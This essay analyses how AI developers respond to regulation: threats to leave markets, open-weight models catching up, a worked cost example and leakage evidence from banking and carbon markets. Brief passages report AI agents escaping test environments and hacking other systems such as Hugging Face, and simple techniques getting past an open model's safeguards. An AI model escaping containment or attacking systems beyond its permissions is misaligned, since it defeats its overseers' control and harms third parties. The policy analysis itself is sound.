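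Those estimates also indicate how much capability a developer gives up by staying below the threshold. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training computation and came out less than six months later. It scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI ability, while GPT-5 scored 150, a difference within the margin of error. A developer that could wait half a year might have had nearly the same capability without crossing the threshold. The Chinese developers may have used less computation simply because they were short of chips. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, so staying below the threshold is a less secure way out than these figures imply.

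Scope can also depend on how a developer releases a model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, but does not yet cover open-weight models. A developer could avoid that review by publishing its model's weights, but would then have trouble charging for the model.

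A developer that keeps a model internal to avoid a release rule gives up sales but can still use the model to write code and run experiments. This exit is worth more when the model speeds up research more. The developer loses the fewest sales in the first few months, when it might have held the model back for testing anyway.

The scope of the AI Act's research exemption is in dispute. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, published by The Next Web in October 2026, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts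 such testing beyond the Act's reach. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The Commission could reply that the Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks from a model's development, a duty that would mean little if the Act applied only after release. It could also argue that an agent that breaks into another company's computers is operating in the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and presumably neither company intended its agents to escape. If the lawyers are right, a developer can run its strongest unreleased models for months without any duty under the Act. Under the Commission's interpretation, a company that sells in Europe would have to comply earlier or give up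 the market.

### Customers who switch

Even without a safety rule, price gives customers a reason to switch to open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares what pairs of models cost to run on hacking tasks that both always solved. In one pair, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and customers who run a model themselves may pay more or less.

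In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their committees had investigated for seven months, with document requests and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. They found that both start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), for uses including customer assistance, coding and taking inventory (Smalley, 2026).

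IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, and Airbnb ran its Qwen models on servers in the United States. Much of this switching therefore doesn't appear in sales figures, so a regulator would have to ask companies which models they run.

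Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the chairs had reason to stress dependence on China because they want the country to build American alternatives. But nobody disputes why companies use Chinese models. The chairs themselves acknowledged in a July letter to DoorDash that the models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customisation (quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). No safety rule drove these companies away from American models, so a regulator should count only the additional customers that a new rule would push out.

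Customers often switch only part of their work to another model. According to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*, DoorDash's code reviewer sends simpler work to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and harder work to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In DoorDash's own tests, the pair did better and cost less than the two Claude models DoorDash had been using. A customer with such a system can move more tasks to the cheaper model whenever the other becomes slower or more expensive. But replacing a model can be slow, and DoorDash estimated six months for one embedded in a larger system. A regulator could ask customers what share of their work they could redirect at once and what share would take months.

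This outside option could get worse. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Customers could then keep running the models they had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind the frontier every month.

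### How far behind open-weight models are

The value of a downloadable (open-weight) model to a customer depends on how closely it matches the best closed one. Epoch AI measures this gap in time. For each day between January and late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model on its index and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test scores and treated the two models as matched if the open one won in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. The average gap was four months, or six when Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

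Government testers have instead asked which older closed model a new open-weight model resembles. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models on software, science, mathematics and hacking. AISI gave GLM-5.2 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated networks to attack, including a 32-step intrusion that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability to make the same kind of comparison for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026.

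| Measurement | Open-weight models | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best available, January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

Both the size of the gap and its trend are uncertain. By AISI's tests, open-weight models are catching up in hacking, where it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap widened slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

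The estimates depend on timing. The gap is smallest on the day a strong open-weight model appears and grows until the next one. AISI and CAISI measured it at its smallest, while Epoch AI averaged it over time. If all three had used the same timing, their estimates would probably be further apart.

The choice of tests matters more. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, and Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. CAISI found the same with GLM-5.2. On a public software test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent against 90 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but on a private test written by CAISI it scored 42 per cent against 80 per cent. *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who run them often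 use outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower an open model's score.

A regulator also needs to know how long today's best closed model will stay unmatched. Past gaps can't fully show this, because the delay is known only for capabilities that open models have already matched, which leaves out the ones that are harder to match. For example, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that on one test, open models had not caught up with OpenAI's o1 after 11 months.

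The gap can disappear for a single skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent at finding known security flaws on the CyberGym test, ahead of Claude Fable 5. Anyone restricting one dangerous capability therefore needs to know the gap in that capability. For planning purposes, a gap of four to seven months in hacking fits most current measurements.

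### What a restriction buys

Suppose a government requires developers to keep a hacking capability from the general public, and an open-weight model will have the same capability in six months. If unrestricted access would cause 10 units of harm a month, the safeguard can prevent about 60 units, because after six months anyone it would have stopped can use the open-weight model. The same safeguard would prevent only about 30 units at a developer three months behind the frontier, because the open-weight model would arrive three months after that developer reached the capability.

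The benefit lasts longer if defenders use the time to fix flaws. If they spent the six months fixing half the flaws that attackers would have used, harm afterwards would run at 5 units a month, preventing another 120 units over the next two years. Without those repairs, the restriction would have been worth a third as much.

In 2026 Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated hacking tools from start to finish on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, the public could download GLM-5.3, which also builds such tools. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between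 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

Defenders still had to fix the flaws they found and get the fixes to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. It succeeded against six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Five months may therefore be enough for a company that updates its software every week but far too short for a hospital with old equipment.

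The restriction may widen the gap. The House Homeland Security Committee says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their capabilities. If followers learn this way, keeping a model from the public slows them down too, and a six-month gap could become eight months. None of the measurements above isolates that effect. A competitor's own caution can also widen the gap, though usually not by much. Z.ai, for example, held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

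### A worked estimate

Kestrel is an invented British developer, and all its figures are illustrative. It earns £500 million a year after the cost of serving customers, £100 million of it in Britain. Parliament passes a law requiring independent tests of every model sold in Britain that is above a size threshold. The tests cost Kestrel £10 million a year. They also delay its British releases, and Kestrel loses a fifth of its British profit, or £20 million, because some customers switch during the delay. Complying therefore costs £30 million a year.

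Moving abroad wouldn't help Kestrel, because the law applies to sales in Britain wherever the seller is based. Withdrawing from Britain would lose it the £100 million profit it makes there and another £20 million from multinational customers. Kestrel could instead sell British customers a smaller, exempt model, which would cost £10 million to build and reduce its British profit by 40 per cent, or £40 million. This is its cheapest way out, at £50 million, so it will accept a rule costing up to that amount, and its slack is £20 million. The table shows the effect of halving and doubling each input in turn.

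| Input | Starting value | Slack if halved (£m) | Slack if doubled (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| British profit lost by selling the smaller model | 40% | 0 | 60 |
| British profit lost to switching during tests | 20% | 30 | 0 |
| British profit | £100m | 10 | 40 |
| Cost of testing | £10m | 25 | 10 |
| Cost of building the smaller model | £10m | 15 | 30 |
| Foreign business lost by withdrawing | £20m | 20 | 20 |

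Slack depends most on how well the exempt model would sell and how many customers would switch during the tests. The foreign business doesn't affect it, because withdrawing is much worse than selling the exempt model. If Parliament extended the law to smaller models, withdrawal would become the cheapest exit and slack would rise to £90 million.

Better open-weight models would have two opposing effects on the estimate. More customers would leave during the tests, but the exempt model would face stronger free competition. If the first loss rose from 20 to 30 per cent and the second from 40 to 60, complying would cost £40 million and the exempt model would cost £70 million, so slack would rise to £30 million. Kestrel would be worse off either way, but it would have less reason to avoid the rule.

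The answer changes if the law instead covers developers based in Britain, wherever they sell. The delay now puts all of Kestrel's business at risk, and losing a fifth of it brings the annual cost of complying to £110 million. Moving costs £60 million once, plus £25 million for each month that research is interrupted, so a three-month interruption brings the total to £135 million. If Kestrel expects the law to last three years, that is £45 million a year, less than the cost of complying, so it moves. It would stay only if the interruption lasted about 11 months or longer, or if it expected Parliament to repeal the law after a year.

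## Telling a real threat to leave from a bluff

Kestrel would accept a British testing law that cost it up to £50 million a year, but only Kestrel knows that. The current law costs it £30 million a year. If Kestrel convinces ministers that it would leave rather than pay more than £20 million a year, they may weaken the law enough to save it £10 million a year. Making the claim costs Kestrel almost nothing, and ministers can prove it false only by keeping the law and seeing whether Kestrel leaves.

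Every developer has the same reason to exaggerate, so a regulator learns very little from a spoken threat. Suppose a developer says it will leave if a rule costs it more than 2, but its real limit may be 5, and each unit of cost removes a unit of harm. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the developer is telling the truth, a rule costing 5 removes 3.5 units of harm on average, even if a developer that leaves goes on causing as much harm as before. A rule costing 2 is certain to remove 2. The stricter rule is better on average until that chance reaches 60 per cent.

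An action is better evidence that a threat to leave is real when bluffers would lose more by taking it than a weaker rule would save them. Suppose a weaker rule would save a developer 3 over the rule's lifetime, and withholding a new model from the country for six months would lose it 4 in sales. That developer would not withhold the model just to look serious. A developer with few customers there might lose only 1, so it could withhold the model as a bluff.

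### A game of complying, evading and leaving

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game between a government and the companies it regulates. The government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company facing tougher enforcement can then leave the market.

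A threat to leave matters most when the government is deciding whether to enforce. In the earlier example, the developer gets 7 if it complies and 5 if it leaves. Suppose it gets 10 if the government tolerates evasion, and 6 if enforcement makes it comply late. It would rather comply late than leave, so a government that knows these numbers will enforce the rule, and the developer will comply from the start. But if the developer persuades the government that it would get 8 by leaving, the government may tolerate evasion for fear of losing the product.

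Companies have many ways to evade rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies can still avoid the EU's AI Act by restructuring themselves or their models, despite provisions meant to prevent this. Lancieri and colleagues expect more compliance when evading costs more than complying, or when companies fear tougher rules later. Where a government lacks the skill or the will to close loopholes, they expect some companies to comply and others to evade.

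They predict "strategic fragmentation" between countries, in which governments would insist on their own rules for matters such as computing infrastructure and training data, and would cooperate when it benefited them, mostly with allies. They also warn of regulatory capture, in which companies steer the rules towards their own interests. Capture makes it hard for outsiders to tell why a government weakened a rule after a threat, because the government may have believed the threat or wanted an excuse.

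The rules in the places a company might move to can also change. Lancieri and colleagues thought the Trump administration's deregulation in early 2025 might encourage companies to move operations to America. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the same administration had put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. A developer that had moved for the lighter rules would have benefited from them for less than 18 months.

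### The case that large markets can be strict

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how strict rules can spread instead of driving business away. His best-known example is California's limits on car emissions. Carmakers would not give up the California market, so they built cleaner cars. Once they had paid for the change, they had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. They even had some reason to want them, since the limits would burden rivals that sold only dirtier cars. Other states adopted California's standards. Researchers still dispute how often this pattern, called the California effect, occurs outside a few industries.

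Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, found a similar pattern in Europe and named it the Brussels effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* notes that she demonstrates it for competition policy, environmental standards, health and safety, data protection and online hate speech. In her account, a jurisdiction can set the standard for the world if it has:

- a large market
- the capacity to write and enforce good rules
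- the will to make them strict
- targets that cannot move, such as consumers
- products that companies cannot cheaply split by market

When all five conditions hold, a company loses too much by leaving the market, cannot escape the rule by relocating, and would spend more on making a second version than on selling the strict one everywhere. For example, after the EU required USB-C charging, Apple adopted it worldwide.

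In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied these ideas to the draft AI Act and tentatively concluded that parts of it would spread beyond the EU. If they are right, most threats to leave Europe are bluffs. They expected companies to sell some EU-compliant products abroad, especially in categories the Act treats as high-risk, such as medical devices. Customers might also take European compliance as a sign of quality, giving companies another reason to use one version everywhere.

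### How well AI models meet the conditions

Siegmann and Anderljung judged the EU market large enough that companies would build compliant products for it rather than abandon it. The EU has less leverage over a developer that sells little there. California has a second kind of leverage, over companies based in the state. Fortune (2025) reports that these include 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, so California's laws can affect products sold worldwide. But companies can weaken that leverage by moving.

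Regulatory capacity is more doubtful. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, compared the €46.5 million planned for the EU's AI Office with the €116 million that Britain had earmarked for its AI Safety Institute. Those were early budgets, but they show that a large market doesn't guarantee many testers. If a government has too few testers, companies are more likely to evade its rules than to leave, because they can stay without obeying.

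The condition about immobile targets holds only for some actors. A hospital or bank that uses an AI model can't easily move, and Hacker and colleagues argue that even small states can regulate such deployers. They think only a few states can enforce rules against foreign developers. The others could gain influence by cooperating in international standards organizations, where each national body usually has one vote. Customers also stay where they are, but they can download an open-weight model from abroad.

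Whether a developer can offer a separate version of its product in Europe depends on the requirement. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a company may have to separate the two versions early in development and then maintain both. Training a frontier model twice would be very expensive, so a rule about what goes into training would probably shape the one model sold everywhere. A developer also can't protect a model's weights from theft for European users alone, but it can switch filters and labels on or off according to the user's location.

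Delay is probably the easiest requirement to confine to one market, because the developer can release the model elsewhere first. A British testing law could therefore delay a model only for British customers while improving it for customers worldwide, because the developer would need only one fix for each flaw the testers found.

### Why critics expect less

Alex Engler's *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (Brookings, 2022) argued that parts of the Act would affect foreign markets but that Europe would not set a comprehensive world standard on its own. Almada and Radu's *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024) went further, arguing that the Act could reduce the global reach of EU policy. Lancieri and colleagues also thought a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments now tie AI regulation to industrial policy and national security.

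Europe's later conduct gives the critics more support, particularly on whether it is willing to be strict. In February 2025 the European Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed AI liability law. That November it proposed simplifying the AI Act and postponing its duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. Fear of losing American products explains only part of this. European companies such as Airbus and ASML, which would find it hard to leave, had also asked for a pause, and the technical standards that companies needed were late.

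Supporters of the Brussels effect can reply that the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers, took effect in August 2025 as planned. They can also point to a letter that OpenAI sent that month to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or a similar framework (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, so it had a reason to want other governments to accept the same work. Lancieri and colleagues predict this kind of support for harmonisation when separate national rules become a burden.

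### What companies threatened and what they did

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company could "cease operating" in the EU if unable to comply with the AI Act. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, called this attempted blackmail (Malay Mail, 2023). Two days after his remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, 2023). The Decoder (2023) argued that OpenAI had never intended to give up more than 500 million potential customers to Google.

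The remark sounds milder in the fuller account in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023). Altman said OpenAI would try to comply but that there were technical limits, and his main worry was that the draft might class models like GPT-4 as high-risk. He was describing an inability to comply, which a regulator can check by asking which requirement the company cannot meet and having engineers examine it.

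OpenAI may still have gained from the episode, because the final Act gave general-purpose models separate duties instead of classing them all as high-risk. Altman had already told Reuters he had heard that the draft would be "pulled back", so his remark may have contributed little to the change.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI opposed it in a letter, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), and predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. The company also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress, who thought companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. OpenAI did not say in the letter that it would do either.

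Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that it covered any company operating in California, wherever its headquarters were. He also complained that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. If Wiener was right about the bill's reach, incorporating elsewhere would not have exempted a company. Not all companies objected, and Fortune (2024) lists Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, among the bill's supporters. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody found out which companies would have left.

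Companies made blunter threats the next year. Wong (2025), in *STATE YIELDS ON AI LAWS*, reports that technology companies told California's politicians they would leave unless the state backed down from restrictive AI rules. Activists said the tactic appeared to have worked. California did pass SB 53, a transparency law for large developers. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) notes that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly.

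OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 but stayed in California after it passed. In July 2026, two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without triggering the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, less than a year after it passed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

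OpenAI may also have seen a commercial advantage in a stricter law. It said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the law would impose similar costs on competitors. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said such requirements could become a "moat" protecting established developers, but that the protections might still be necessary.

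SB 53 provides little evidence of how developers would respond to a strict law. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes legislators trading away safety and liability provisions before it passed. Governments often soften or drop the rules most likely to drive companies out. The laws that pass may therefore make companies look more willing to stay than they are, so a regulator shouldn't infer from them that every threat to leave is a bluff.

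In 2025, OpenAI wanted to restructure its business, which began as a non-profit, and about $19 billion in funding was tied to the plan. It made no public threat to leave California, but *OpenAI denies that it’s weighing a ‘last-ditch’ California exit amid regulatory pressure* (Loizos, 2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that executives were discussing a move as opposition grew. The company said it had no plans to leave. A company that is seriously considering a move may keep quiet about it, because the news would unsettle staff and investors.

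In October 2025 California's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. According to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025), his concessions from the company included a promise to remain in the state. The promise gained California little if OpenAI would have stayed anyway, though it may make later threats to leave less convincing. He sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026.

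Companies have carried out smaller withdrawals from Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. Meta lost little revenue by withholding them because it gave the models away, and it kept selling advertising on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. Apple also held back its AI features and released them on European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after their American release. Meta blamed uncertainty about European regulation, especially privacy law, and Apple blamed competition law, so neither case is direct evidence of the AI Act's effect.

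In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, citing legal uncertainties and measures that it said went beyond the AI Act. The code is voluntary, so Meta could refuse it and stay in the EU market, but it still had to meet the Act's duties by other means.

Lancieri and colleagues cite China as a case of full withdrawal, saying Google and Meta pulled out rather than comply with censorship laws. That describes Google better than Meta, because China blocked Facebook in 2009. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010 and redirected users to Hong Kong, after hackers in China had attacked it. It left a huge market, though it trailed the local search company Baidu there, and China did not relax its censorship to win Google back. Both companies continued to sell advertising to Chinese businesses seeking customers abroad, so neither lost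 all its Chinese revenue.

### Five tests, applied to OpenAI in California

A regulator that hears a threat can first check whether the proposed move would escape the rule at all. If it would, five questions help to show how serious the threat is:

- What would the company lose that it could not sell or take with it, including staff who would refuse to move?
- How much of its revenue and profit comes from the market?
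- Did it carry out earlier threats, and did it return after earlier withdrawals?
- Would rivals take its customers, or would they leave too?
- Has it lobbied for the same rule, or for part of it?

In November 2026 Newsom proposed much stricter rules for California, including an emergency power to shut AI systems down and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Suppose OpenAI threatened to leave over these rules. Moving its headquarters would not exempt it from a rule that covered every model offered in California, but it might escape the cap if the cap applied only to research done in the state.

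Many of OpenAI's researchers work in San Francisco, and some would refuse to move. Its data centres are less of an obstacle to leaving, because the largest is in Texas. California has between 11 and 12 per cent of the US population and many of the technology companies that buy AI services, so withholding ChatGPT there would be expensive. Google and Anthropic could take the customers OpenAI gave up, though they would have to follow the same rules.

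OpenAI's record also makes a full withdrawal unlikely. It dropped its European threat in two days, and in 2023 it restored ChatGPT in Italy within about a month of blocking it there over a privacy order. It has asked California for monitoring during development, which a stricter law might include. But it did not ask for a shutdown power or a cap on self-improvement, so its support for monitoring doesn't show that it would accept either.

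California could reasonably treat a threat by OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the state as a bluff. A threat to put its next research team in Texas deserves more attention, particularly if the cap applied only within California. PYMNTS reports that Texas is trying to attract AI companies by promising fewer restrictions, and OpenAI could expand there while keeping its headquarters in San Francisco. California could ask to see the leases, computing contracts and hiring plans for such a move in confidence. If OpenAI had none of these, the move would probably be at least months away.

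## Measuring how much harm moves outside

If OpenAI put its next research team in Texas, California would lose some jobs, but the team's work might be just as risky. A regulator that sees a company leave still has to find out how much of the activity continues elsewhere and how dangerous it is there.

Suppose a rule removes 100 units of risky activity within its scope and 33 reappear outside. The leakage rate is then 33 per cent, and activity falls by 67 units overall. But if each unit outside is three times as harmful as a unit inside, the 33 units do as much harm as 99 units inside, so the rule barely reduces total harm.

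Let L be the leakage rate and h the harm from a unit outside divided by the harm from a unit inside. The share of the harm that the rule really removes is then

1 − Lh

so the rule backfires once h exceeds 1/L. At a leakage rate of 5 per cent, activity outside would have to be 20 times as harmful to cancel the gain, and the regulator hardly needs to know h. At 80 per cent, activity only a quarter more harmful than before would cancel it.

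Leakage can also be negative, as when British testing leads a developer to fix a flaw for all its customers.

### Comparing places with and without the rule

Counting an activity before and after a rule gives a poor estimate of leakage, because other things change in the meantime. Suppose Britain requires AI services to refuse certain hacking requests, and some users turn to unregulated services instead. The table gives invented figures for how many of these requests each kind of service fulfils in a month, in Britain and in a similar country without the rule.

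| Requests fulfilled | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, regulated services | 400 | 330 | −70 |
| Comparison country, same services | 400 | 430 | +30 |
| Britain, unregulated services | 100 | 153 | +53 |
| Comparison country, unregulated services | 100 | 120 | +20 |

The leakage rate is 33 per cent after allowing for growth in use that would have happened anyway. We estimate that growth from the comparison country. Without the rule, the regulated services would probably have grown by 30 in Britain too. They fell by 70, so the rule cut their total by 100. The unregulated services grew by 53 but would have gained 20 without the rule, so the rule added 33. Calculating the rate from the British figures alone would give 53/70, or 76 per cent, because it ignores this growth.

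Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two places would have changed in the same way without the rule. Researchers check this assumption by seeing whether the two places followed similar trends before the rule. When no single place is similar enough, researchers can combine several into a "synthetic control" that matches the regulated place's history.

The method gives a wrong estimate if the activity leaks into the comparison group. Suppose a rule cuts an activity by 20 units at home, and 10 of them move to the comparison country. The gap between the two countries widens by 30, so a researcher who looked only at the gap would count the leakage as part of the rule's success and overstate the cut at home by half. To avoid this, the researcher needs a comparison group that neither the rule nor the leakage affects.

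Researchers also have to decide where to look for the missing activity. They can count it only in places they have data on, so many estimates are lower bounds.

### Bank lending

One of the cleaner measurements comes from bank regulation. A capital requirement sets the share of a bank's risk-weighted lending that it must fund with its owners' money and similar capital instead of ordinary borrowing. Capital is expensive, so a bank facing a higher requirement tends to lend less. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) examined whether other lenders replaced the lost lending in Britain between 1998 and 2007.

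During those years the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's bank regulator, set a separate requirement for each bank, ranging from 8 to 23 per cent. Its rules covered 104 banks in the study, of which 48 were British-owned and 56 were British subsidiaries of foreign banks. They did not cover 173 branches of foreign banks, which are legally part of their parent companies. The branches lent in Britain under their home countries' rules, which typically required 8 per cent, while the regulated banks faced an average requirement of about 11 per cent.

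A recession could reduce lending by both regulated banks and branches, hiding any leakage. Aiyar and colleagues therefore used only the part of the fall in regulated lending that changes in the requirements could explain. These changes were fairly close to an experiment because the regulator based its decisions mainly on how banks organised and reported their business, and a bank's loan losses did not predict when its requirement would change. The researchers also matched each branch to the regulated banks that lent to the same industries.

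When a branch's regulated competitors cut their lending growth by 1 per cent because of a higher requirement, the branch raised its own by about 3 per cent. But branches were much smaller, lending £630 million on average against £9.5 billion for regulated banks. One per cent of all regulated lending was about £9.9 billion and 3 per cent of all branch lending was about £3.3 billion, so leakage was about a third of the lending that regulated banks cut.

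This figure is probably a lower bound, because companies could also borrow from banks abroad or sell bonds. Aiyar and colleagues expected those routes to matter less, since lenders need local knowledge to judge most borrowers. They also warned against applying the figure to other countries, or to Britain in later years, because foreign branches there were growing. The study measures loans, so the leakage of risk could be higher or lower, depending on how carefully the branches lent and who would bear their losses.

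Some banking groups had both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain. Preliminary results suggested that these groups moved loans from one to the other more than unrelated banks took business from each other. In *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) concluded that making each group choose one legal form would not solve the problem and that regulators in different countries would have to cooperate.

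In the United States, the alternative lenders were shadow banks, which make loans without taking deposits and so escape much of bank regulation. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018), by Greg Buchak and three co-authors, reports that shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. It compares places where local banks faced larger and smaller increases in regulation, and finds that banks shrank most where the burden grew most, while shadow banks filled part of the gap. Its model attributes roughly 60 per cent of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30 per cent to better technology.

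The 60 per cent is a share of what shadow banks gained, not of what banks lost, so it is not a leakage rate. It is still a useful warning against attributing every customer's move to an unregulated AI model to regulation, since some would have moved without any rule. In a later paper, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues conclude that regulators have to analyse banks and shadow banks together, because each responds to what the other does.

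### Carbon emissions

Since 2005 the European Union has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry. Companies must hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they can trade allowances. Emissions can leak if factories move abroad or if foreign producers take customers from European ones. They can also leak through fuel markets, because when Europe burns less fuel, the world price of fuel falls and other countries burn more.

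Economists' simulations mostly predicted moderate leakage, typically 2 to 20 per cent, according to Kuusi and Wang (2022) in *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*. They also cite a simulation in which an American carbon tax caused leakage of 7 per cent overall but nearly 60 per cent in iron and steel. Even when average leakage is low, a policy can therefore mostly move pollution elsewhere in a particular industry.

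Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked for leakage in actual trade. They estimated the carbon emitted in making Europe's imports and exports, and tested whether trade shifted more in industries where the carbon market imposed higher costs. They found no evidence that it had. Costs varied enough for an effect to show up, ranging from 0.1 to 50 per cent of a product's final price in preliminary results from the same project (*Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*).

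The finding applies to a weak version of the policy. The trade data covered only 2004, 2007 and 2011, and companies received most of their allowances free in those years. An allowance cost about €3 in 2013, compared with about €80 in January 2022. A study that finds no evidence of leakage may also be too imprecise to rule it out. If the estimate is 5 per cent with a margin of error of 30 percentage points either way, leakage could be anywhere from zero to about a third.

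Multinational companies are a harder test because they already have factories elsewhere. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) examined where such companies produced their emissions. According to Kuusi and Wang, an earlier version of the paper, covering 2007 to 2014, found no significant shift in emissions out of Europe.

Kuusi and Wang found some leakage in trade data for 60 countries from 2000 to 2018. They estimated that the carbon market had raised the carbon intensity of Europe's imports (the emissions behind each euro of goods) by 4 per cent and lowered that of its exports. Their data cover more of the years when the rules were tightening, which may explain part of the difference from earlier studies. The 4 per cent is not a leakage rate, because it does not compare extra emissions abroad with the emissions cut in Europe.

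Free allowances may not explain why leakage was so small, although the EU gave them out partly to limit it. Kuusi and Wang describe a 2021 working paper by Ulmer that compared industries just above and just below the threshold for receiving free allowances and found little difference in trade. Perhaps moving a steelworks costs so much that few companies would have done it at those prices even without the allowances.

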